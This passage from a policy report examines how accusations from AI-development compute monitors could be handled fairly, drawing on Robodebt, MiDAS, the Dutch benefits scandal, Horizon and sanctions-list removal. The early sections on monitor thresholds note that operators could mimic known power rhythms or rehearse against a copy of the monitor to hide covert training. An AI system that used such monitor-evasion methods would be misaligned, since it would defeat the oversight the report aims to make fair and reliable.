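The first part of Cankaya's remedy is to test the system before using it, to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them. An operator's excuse can then be compared with a known rate. A rough rate already exists for bit flips. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015, one of which found up to one memory error per billion hours of a device's operation and the other up to thirty. Even at the higher rate, a site with 100,000 devices should see about 26 errors a year, so an operator who blamed bit flips for 26 failed hashes in one week would not be credible. No comparable rate exists for software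 faults, though a genuine fault should also affect other operators doing similar work.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of the power rhythms each site's hardware is known to produce, and discount them. They warn that an operator who knows the list could adjust a hidden training run to imitate one of those rhythms.

In the second part, both sides agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably ends in a ruling of technical error or malice. Cankaya does not specify the steps, and asks readers what could be borrowed from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons agreements. Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response that could supply them. A standing commission of experts, like those set up under past arms control agreements, could handle the first request for clarification. The verifier could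 then sample the suspect site more often, and later run tests that disclose more than a yes or no. If doubt remained, people, starting with the company's own employees, could examine its declarations directly. As a last resort, the verifier would read the company's code.

An innocent company reveals more of its secrets at each step and might still be unable to clear itself. If a fault cannot be reproduced, the evidence may never show whether it came from error or malice, and the result would then depend on who bears the burden of proof.

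### Choosing a threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and someone must decide how high it has to be to trigger a flag. Raising the threshold protects the innocent but lets more violations through. In Kimpson's experiment, a monitor that had learned only text generation raised constant alarms during idling. Including idle recordings when setting the threshold stopped those alarms, but the monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training. The most cautious verifier could flag only an energy total too high for any honest run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that, under that rule, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's capacity.

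Nuclear safeguards face the same trade-off. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they measure, and because no measurement is exact, a small shortfall may be theft or measurement error. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by having the plant's physical inventory taken again, which is slow and expensive. A false alarm at an honest plant leads to a recount, so the system can tolerate more false alarms than if each one led to sanctions.

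Inspection theory, which applies game theory to inspectors and those they inspect, also covers how the threshold affects the decision to cheat. Let G be the gain from cheating and L the loss from a penalty. If a cheat is penalised with probability d and an honest party with probability f, honesty is the better choice only when (d − f) × L is greater than G. False accusations therefore weaken deterrence, because honesty offers less protection from the penalty.

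This effect can be large when checks are frequent. A company that runs 1,000 honest workloads under the monitor in the first example has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. If one of the 1,000 were a violation, the chance of at least one flag would be 98%. If a single flag brought the full penalty, cheating would raise the company's risk of being penalized by only 35 percentage points, so the penalty would have to be almost three times the gain to deter cheating. Without false positives, a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough.

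Inspectors may be able to use a stricter threshold when a violation involves many workloads because, as Cankaya points out, a secret cheat has to avoid detection every time. If a monitor catches only 10% of violations, a project with 50 of them has a 99.5% chance of being caught at least once, assuming the chance of catching each one is independent of the others. But Cankaya warns that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise in secret until it found a method that reliably avoided detection.

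The right threshold also depends on what a flag leads to. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false positives in order to catch every run, and a cloud provider to want a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. More generally, if penalising an innocent party does harm C, and letting a violator go does harm H, a penalty is justified only when the probability of guilt is above C ÷ (C + H).

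A request for an explanation does little harm to an innocent company. If missing a violation would be 20 times worse, the request is justified whenever the probability of a violation is above about 5%, so a single flag from the first example is enough. For prison, we can use the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. C is then ten times H, and the probability of guilt must exceed 91%. Two independent flags would meet that standard, but two flags from monitors that share half their false positives would give a probability of only 15%. The overnight shutdown of the cloud company's 2,000 chips is harsher than a request for an explanation but milder than prison, and the harm to an innocent company grows with each day the inquiry takes.

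## What happened when governments let software find fraud?

Officials in Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and Britain penalised thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, after relying on computer systems that were faulty or whose output proved less than the officials assumed. Most of the accused were benefit claimants or ran small post offices. None of the four cases concerned AI development, but they offer some of the best evidence of what happens when officials penalise people before checking an automated finding. Putting the harm right took many years, and in some cases was unfinished in 2026.

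### Robodebt

Australia bases many welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office receives employers' figures for a whole year or period of employment. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the welfare department compared the two sets of figures to find people it had overpaid, in a programme that became known as Robodebt.

The flaw was in how the department converted yearly pay into fortnightly pay. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts*, the department added up a year's pay from every employer the person had worked for while on benefits, then multiplied the total by the share of the year spent on benefits. It then treated the result as if it had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts.

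Suppose a shop keeps a casual worker on its books all year. The worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. For the other 13, the shop offers no shifts, so the worker claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and correctly reports no income. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The worker earns A$26,000 in total. If that pay is spread evenly over the year, A$13,000 of it falls in the fortnights on benefits, or A$1,000 in each.

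| | What really happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The worker owes nothing but gets a bill for A$5,850. The system at first added a 10% recovery fee automatically if someone did not reply, which would bring the bill to A$6,435. Averaging is reliable only when pay is steady, and according to Austaxpolicy, almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income in those years. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), describes a casual security guard who received a bill for A$3,777.43 that the department later cut to zero.

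The department had matched tax data for years, but staff had investigated only about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches a year. They asked employers for payroll records, and department guidelines allowed averaging only after every other method had failed. Under the new system, the department planned 783,000 reviews in one year and stopped asking employers. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

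Several safeguards failed. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. Officials then left averaging out of their proposal to Cabinet and falsely wrote that the method of assessing income would not change. Glenn concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, and focused on whether people could understand and use the system. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) praised the department's "significant progress". That November the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

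The government promised refunds and, in November 2020, agreed to pay another A$112 million. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The administrators expect to pay the last individual claims in July 2028, thirteen years after the programme began.

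Changes to the law have been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a six-year limit on recovering old debts and a legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms and a clear route to review. Legal Aid NSW was still calling for the six-year limit in 2026, according to The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*.

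### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia and let software make findings of fraud. It introduced the software, MiDAS, in October 2013. A US federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019). When MiDAS found a mismatch between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. A claimant who didn't answer within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud, and the penalty was four times the alleged overpayment.

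Michigan's MiDAS software produced 53,633 fraud cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state first reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported. The 93% covers only this first group. In a later batch of about 28,000, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

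Michigan ultimately reversed about 44,000 of the more than 62,000 cases it reviewed, or 70%, WKAR (2017) reported. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people and began refunding $20.8 million. Everyone in that review had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, so tens of thousands of wrongly accused people never used the state's appeals system.

The state settled one lawsuit in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle another, according to Bridge Michigan. Staff must now review every accusation of fraud. But in 2021 Bridge Michigan quoted a woman whom the agency was still pursuing for money after clearing her of fraud.

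Michigan later made the opposite mistake when the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, without replacing them, to pay claims faster. It overpaid more than $6 billion on claims it should have flagged for review, according to an audit described in Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023).

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not document a few hundred euros of their share, or made a small mistake on a form, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often more than €10,000.

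*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a risk model that helped choose whom to check from 2013 to 2019. The model was trained on earlier cases and gave each application a score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but did not know why the model had picked them. A high score only triggered this review, but it exposed the family to a rule that turned small errors into ruinous debts.

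The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. It offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

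### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of the Post Office's branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office usually made the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and it often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. Faults in Horizon could make a shortfall appear when no money was missing. Sub-postmasters had to accept Horizon's balance to keep trading, and those who signed off figures they knew to be wrong could be charged with false accounting.

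The Post Office prosecuted many of these cases itself, so it was the investigator, the alleged victim and the prosecutor. More than 1,000 people faced prosecution, and over 10,000 are seeking redress, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that Horizon's faults could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

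Redress has been slow too. The government had paid more than £1 billion by June 2025, but *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a drawn-out and adversarial claims process. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in one of the schemes by the end of the year and asked Fujitsu for an immediate payment (*Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, Morning Star, 2026). Meanwhile, the Post Office was objecting to an appeal over Capture, an older accounting program. An influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe (*Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Flinders, 2026).

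English law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought that most computer errors were easy to detect or came from mistakes in data entry, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

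A defendant can rebut this presumption in theory, but the evidence of a fault is usually in error logs and maintenance records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's reasoning was wrong from the start.

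In a paper announced in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), experts proposed a new approach to proving computer evidence. Just over four years later, the Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The consultation closed in April 2025, and the government that ran it left office in 2026. No reform appears to have become law.

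The practical argument for some presumption of reliability is that phone and camera records appear in so many trials that proving each device reliable from scratch would be slow and expensive. A narrower rule could require the accuser to disclose known faults first and prove reliability only if the accused raised a real doubt. A tribunal would face the same choice with an AI development monitor. If it presumed that the monitor worked, the accused company would have to find a fault in software it might not be allowed to inspect.

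### The faults these cases share

In each case the accused had to disprove the accusation. Normally whoever claims a debt or alleges a crime must prove it. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof to save money, since collecting payroll records from employers had been the expensive part. Glenn describes Ms H, who received a bill for A$5,874.53 because the tax data showed her working all year for a business she had left in November. She had told the department this when she first claimed benefits. Staff asked for payslips, but the business had changed hands several times. She asked the department to contact the employer and learned that this was her responsibility. Her debt eventually fell to zero.

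Asking the accused for records can be fair if they hold the records and knew they would need them. Robodebt failed that test because the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years, while the department asked about pay from six or seven years earlier. The department also had the power to demand old payslips, which claimants lacked. The cloud company accused over its bulk test would be better placed, because it runs the computers and can keep the job logs. An accused researcher whose employer holds the logs would be in a position closer to a sub-postmaster's.

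People often received no notice, or one they could not understand. Robodebt's early letters omitted the compliance helpline's number and did not properly explain averaging. They asked people to "confirm" their income, so a claimant who saw a correct yearly total and confirmed it could trigger a false debt. One woman, Ms G, received her letters through an online account she had set up only for health insurance. She found the debt notice a few days before giving birth, and debt collectors had the case before she could deal with it. According to Rane (2025), in *Position*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho won a class action against a formula that cut their care budgets, partly because the notices made it so hard to work out why a budget had been cut.

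Even people who knew what they were accused of could not always see the evidence. Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. In Australia, the Federal Court approved the first Robodebt settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), where the judge saw little sign that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These documents supported a new claim that officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent, and led to the much larger settlement of 2026.

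Governments usually took the money before the appeal. Michigan took wages and tax refunds, and Australia used private debt collectors and deducted money from later benefits. Someone living on benefits may be unable to pay rent while waiting for a refund, just as a small AI company might not survive a shutdown that an appeal later reversed. The Royal Commission recommended that the department stop collecting a debt while the benefit recipient disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. In 2017, Michigan committed to a similar pause for fraud findings under appeal.

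Some reviews were also too shallow to help. A Ms D challenged a Robodebt bill of A$2,203.24 online, and she told Glenn that she got a text message at two the next morning upholding it. An expert in the department later recalculated the debt using her payslips, and it fell to A$332.21.

Finally, individual wins did not stop the systems from being used against other people. An Australian tribunal rejected averaging in about 29 decisions up to May 2017. The Federal Court found that the government neither followed those rulings nor appealed to a court for a final answer. The Royal Commission recommended publishing such decisions and bringing the important ones to senior officials' attention. In Britain the Post Office settled a case in 2004 after an expert had criticised Horizon, then continued to prosecute other sub-postmasters.

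Officials also misread the small number of appeals. In a 2015 pilot of about 2,600 people, the Australian department recorded only 45 appeals and noted that this was below the normal rate. Reviewers had decided eight of them and changed the result in seven. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) advises agencies to watch the number of challenges, because a high rate may reveal a flawed system. The Australian pilot and the Michigan review suggest that a low rate is weak evidence that a system is sound, since people may not know how to appeal or may not think it worthwhile.

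### How much of the harm came from automation?

For Robodebt's first year, staff made its central error by hand, applying the same averaging to 100,000 cases that the software later used. The debts were unlawful whether staff or software calculated them. Automation spread the error to many more cases, because human investigators could never have handled 783,000 reviews a year.

Australian officials also made a related mistake outside Robodebt. When they could not tell which benefit fortnight someone's pay was earned in, they spread it across neighbouring fortnights, which the law did not permit, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation*. One such case reached the High Court of Australia in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026). The department had a grocery worker's weekly payslips, but the weeks did not line up with his benefit fortnights. He lost,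 and Legal Aid NSW said the ruling confirmed that the department had lawful ways to calculate such debts. Replacing software with staff would not have settled how the law allowed the department to calculate them.

In the Netherlands, the risk model affected who came under suspicion, but people wrote and enforced the all-or-nothing rule. Some of the worst treatment did not depend on the model. The Dutch National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that officials had stopped the benefits of 232 families because they suspected a childminding agency of fraud. Faults in the Horizon software created false shortfalls, but people decided to prosecute and to withhold evidence.

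MiDAS provides the strongest evidence against full automation. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), Robert Charette reported that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. An error rate of 44% is still far too high, so adding a person to the process was not enough.

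Rane argues that modern AI is incompatible with due process because even its makers cannot fully explain its decisions. That is a serious problem for complex models, but Robodebt did not use one. Its method was simple division, which a one-page letter could have explained. The accused needed a lawful rule and someone with the authority to correct the result. An AI development monitor could likewise be accurate and easy to explain while enforcing an unfair rule, such as the MIRI draft's assumption that unauthorised training aims at superintelligence.

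### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed closer investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes its history. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and limited it to 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality, gender or age. Caseworkers investigated the applications it flagged, and the model could not reject an application itself. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

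Tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The developers changed the weight given to different cases in the training data, which reduced the bias in tests. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for about three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. The pilot also produced no convincing evidence that the model chose better than the city's caseworkers.

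Amsterdam then abandoned Smart Check, after spending about €500,000 on it. Landau and colleagues recommend building such an "off-ramp" into every automated system that affects individuals, though they recognise that it is hard to use one after a large investment. The city had made stopping easier by testing on a small scale and by making an investigation the only consequence of a flag. Applicants the model wrongly flagged still faced extra scrutiny, but they did not receive a debt or fraud penalty because of its score.

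## How do people and companies get off a sanctions list?

Most people and companies on a sanctions list have to persuade the officials who put them there to remove them, although judges have intervened when officials misread the evidence or gave the accused no chance to answer it. Such a list names people, groups or companies that others must not pay, supply or, in the case of a no-fly list, carry. Software may confuse an innocent party with somebody on the list, a mistake that a passport can often correct. A government may also have listed someone without good reason. The accused must then overturn the government's judgement, often without seeing all the evidence for it.

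### Confusion with a listed name

Banks and other businesses use software to compare customers' names with the lists. An exact comparison would miss a listed man who spells his name differently, so many programs use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. One simple score counts how many letters would have to change to turn one name into the other. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" differ in two of eight letters, which makes them 75% similar. "Maria Hansen" and "Mario Jansen" differ in two of eleven, which makes them 82% similar. A threshold low enough to catch both spellings of Mohammed would therefore also confuse Maria Hansen with Mario Jansen, though a date of birth would usually tell them apart.

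In 2011 a California car dealer told Sergio Ramirez that he could not buy on credit because he was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). His name only resembled a listed one. TransUnion, a large American credit bureau, had "simply cross-checked" first and last names against the US Treasury's list, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a passage quoted by Law & Crime. It did not check dates of birth. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that TransUnion could not confirm that any alert it had sold was accurate.

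Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that most of them could not claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent businesses reports on only 1,853 of them during the seven months at issue, while the alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in its files, according to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. The majority held that only the 1,853 had suffered concrete harm. By the same reasoning, an American company might have no claim over a monitor's false flag until someone acted on it, even if the flag made inspectors more suspicious the next time.

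Banks publish little about how many of their sanctions alerts are false. Consultants and software vendors often put the share above 90%, but outsiders can rarely check their data, and many of these firms sell ways to reduce false alerts. A high share would not be surprising, because very few bank customers are on a sanctions list.

Someone whom software has confused with a listed person cannot ask for removal, because they were never on the list. They need a record showing that they are somebody else. The US government gives misidentified air travellers a number to enter when they book, which helps airlines' screening distinguish them from the listed person. A bank can record that it has ruled out a match, but other banks will not see that record.

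### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent eleven years on the UN's list of people linked to Al-Qaida. The Security Council committee that runs the list added him in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. He received neither the evidence nor a hearing.

In its first *Kadi* judgment (2008), the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on Kadi's assets. The EU had argued that it was only carrying out a Security Council decision, but the judges held that EU measures still had to respect fundamental rights. They accepted that the EU could not warn Kadi before the first freeze, since he might have moved the money, but held that it owed him the reasons soon afterwards. They left the freeze in force for three months so that the EU could repair its procedure.

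The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. In the second *Kadi* judgment (2013), the judges examined those reasons. They required at least one reason to have a sufficiently solid factual basis, and they put the burden of proof on the EU. If the EU withheld evidence, the court would decide without it. One allegation was too vague to answer, and the EU had produced no evidence to support the others against Kadi's rebuttals.

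By then the UN had removed him through the Office of the Ombudsperson, which the Security Council created in December 2009 under pressure from cases like his. According to the United Nations, any person, group or company on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list can apply for removal to the Ombudsperson, who is independent and whom the Secretary-General appoints.

Yassine Chekkouri's successful application shows how the process works. The Ombudsperson passed it to the committee in June 2023, then spent six months collecting information from governments and four months in dialogue with Chekkouri's side. The committee received a report in April 2024, discussed it in June, and removed Chekkouri from the list in August, fourteen months after receiving the application.

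The Ombudsperson's access to evidence depends on what governments choose to share. *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reports that the office had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information by September 2024. In the two cases completed in the previous six months, seven governments had not replied to the office's requests. Applicants receive a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report, but only after the committee has decided. Until 2024, they received only a summary.

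A recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the name on the list or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. A single government therefore cannot block a removal just by objecting in the committee.

By late September 2024 the office had accepted 111 applications. The committee had decided 102 of them through the full process, granting 71 and denying 31, a success rate of 70%. That rate doesn't measure how many listings were wrong from the start, because the Ombudsperson asks whether a reasonable and credible basis for the listing exists today. Someone who has left Al-Qaida can therefore succeed, and someone who never had any links to it can win without a ruling that the original listing was a mistake. Malanjum acknowledges that the applicant "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing".

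The office received no new applications in the six months to September 2024, and Malanjum suspects that many listed people do not know it exists. It also lacks full control over its staff, and a UN cash shortage has made in-person interviews with applicants harder to arrange. Its mandate expires in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

The Security Council sometimes removes names itself, without the Ombudsperson, but few applicants have the political support for that. In 2025 it removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*.

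People on the UN's other lists, including those for North Korea and the Taliban, have no access to the Ombudsperson. They apply for removal through a UN office called the Focal Point, which cannot recommend an outcome. If the Security Council ever created a new list to punish breaches of an AI agreement, the accused would have an Ombudsperson only if the Council chose to provide one.

### The No Fly List

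For years the US government refused to say whether a traveller was on its No Fly List. Thirteen Americans who had been unable to board flights challenged this in *Latif v. Holder* (2014). A federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government had to tell them whether they were on the list, give whatever reasons it could safely disclose, and let them respond. The government then told seven of them that they were not on the list.

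In 2015, the US government adopted a procedure that lets Americans who are refused boarding and file a complaint learn whether they are on the No Fly List. Those who are can ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons and reply in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. There is no live hearing, and the government can shorten or withhold the summary to protect national security. A federal appeals court upheld this procedure in 2019. Foreign travellers do not get the same confirmation of whether they are listed.

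Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, learned in 2010 that he was on the No Fly List. He says FBI agents offered to get him off it if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016, during his lawsuit, without explaining why it had listed or removed him. It then argued that he had nothing left to sue about. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for the same conduct. If a government could end a case by removing the name, it could avoid defending its reasons.

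### The Entity List

The list that matters most to AI and chip companies is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which US officials have threatened to use against Moonshot. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury runs it. A majority can add a company, but removal requires a unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list even if all the others vote to remove it.

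The standard of proof for a listing is low. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. In January 2025 the department listed Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.AI, for helping to modernise China's military through its AI work.

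A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it, but it has no right to a hearing or to see the evidence. The committee is supposed to vote within 30 days of its members receiving the request, though they can agree to postpone. The company cannot appeal the result within the department. Going to court is also difficult, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law judges normally use to overturn arbitrary government decisions. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

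The department announces removals but doesn't publish the number of failed requests, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, got off the list by changing its business. The department listed the company in February 2024, saying that Egypt's government had used its products for censorship and mass surveillance. It removed Sandvine that October, after the company had begun to pull out of dozens of countries.

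That route does not help a company that did nothing wrong. Just Security proposes listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, then easing the pressure if they make verifiable commitments to stop distillation campaigns and dismantle the networks of fraudulent accounts. A company that never had such accounts could not dismantle them, and its denial would look like a refusal to cooperate.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

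Companies have had more success in court against the Pentagon, whose list of "Chinese military companies" courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The June 2026 edition added dozens of companies, including AI, robotics and semiconductor firms, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Listed companies cannot sell to the Department of Defense. From 2027 the department must also stop buying their products through third parties, as DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* notes.

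The phone maker Xiaomi won the first important case. The Pentagon put it on an earlier version of the list in January 2021, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI, and an award its founder had received from a Chinese ministry. A judge suspended the listing in March, and in May the Pentagon agreed to remove the company.

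Five years later, another judge found even plainer mistakes. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that tests and makes drugs for other companies, sued in June 2026, days after the Pentagon listed it. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the listing within two months, pending a final ruling, in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

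The Pentagon had written that a Chinese state-owned company's investment fund held 5.32% of WuXi, but according to the Pentagon's sources, WuXi shares made up 5.32% of the fund. WuXi calculated that the fund's holding was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company, and that a 5.32% stake would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

The Pentagon also described WuXi as a partner of military-linked universities in research that the Chinese government had approved. The Pentagon's source listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory, and it listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for one of the studies. Boasberg remarked that, by the Pentagon's reasoning, Michigan would also be a Chinese military company.

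WuXi had tried to prevent this by briefing officials in 2024, answering their written questions and meeting them again in November 2025. It did not know at that meeting that the deputy defence secretary had already told Congress the company belonged on the list. The published justification was a single sentence, and WuXi did not see the internal report behind it until it sued. It could not use a general meeting to correct a percentage it had never seen. Meanwhile, customers cancelled contracts, and the law generally does not let a company recover such losses from the US government.

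Eleven days after Boasberg's ruling, the D.C. Circuit appeals court decided that companies must get that chance. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in January 2024. In October, while Hesai's lawsuit was pending, the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately replaced it with one based partly on new evidence. The court held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that the Pentagon should first have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

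Hesai had to show that the listing did more than damage its reputation. It met this test because listed companies automatically lose the right to compete for some government contracts. The judges compared this to a 1971 case in which a police chief posted a woman's name in liquor shops, which both shamed her and made it illegal to sell her alcohol. The distinction matters to AI developers because an official's accusation on X may damage a company's reputation as much as a listing, but does not by itself change the company's legal rights.

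The judges did not require Hesai to prove that its answer would have changed the outcome, since nobody could know what it would have written about evidence it had not seen. But they left the company on the list while the Pentagon corrected the procedure, as they had done in earlier terrorism cases. The Pentagon had in any case listed Hesai again in June 2026.

The drone maker DJI lost on the same question in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit published four days before the Hesai ruling. The Pentagon had listed DJI in October 2022 without warning, rejected its request for removal and listed it three more times. DJI argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, and the court rejected this because DJI still led the world market. DJI had not pressed the argument about government contracts that won Hesai's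 case.

The judges also accepted thin evidence on whether the Chinese government was helping DJI. The Pentagon relied on an article about a state programme that offered subsidies and tax breaks and had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 technology centres. The article did not show that DJI had received any of that money, but the judges considered this a reasonable inference. The law requires only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

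DJI did win on one point. The Pentagon had to explain why it thought the company contributed to China's defence industry, but had blacked out all of that explanation except the heading. The lower court had supplied its own reasons from other parts of the file. The appeals judges ruled that a court cannot do that, and told the lower court to look again. That court may now read the blacked-out section and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

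The routes differ most in who has the last word:

| List | Who decides on removal | What the accused can see | Time taken | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN ISIL and Al-Qaida list | A committee of 15 states, after an independent recommendation | A redacted report, after the decision | 13 to 14 months in two recent cases | 71 of 102 requests granted by September 2024 |
| US No Fly List | The head of the Transportation Security Administration | For Americans, their status and sometimes a summary of reasons | Six years for Fikre | No published rate |
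| US Entity List | A committee of departments, by unanimous vote | A brief published reason | A 30-day voting period that members can extend | No published rate |
| Pentagon list | The Pentagon, subject to review by judges | Unclassified evidence, which the Pentagon must now disclose before listing | Two months for WuXi's suspension, over two years for Hesai's ruling | Xiaomi removed, WuXi's listing suspended, Hesai and DJI still listed after their rulings |

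### Why governments want speed and secrecy

Speed matters most when a warning would let the accused hide something. The European judges allowed the first freeze of Kadi's assets without notice because a bank balance can disappear in minutes. In 1974 the US Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning for a similar reason.

The Pentagon made this argument against Hesai too, claiming that companies with advance notice might spin off assets or conceal who owns them. The D.C. Circuit was unconvinced, since Hesai was publicly traded and already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. Just Security cites research by the risk intelligence company Kharon showing that Chinese technology firms evaded restrictions by creating new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Keeping the listing secret beforehand would not have stopped them, because they acted after it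 was public.

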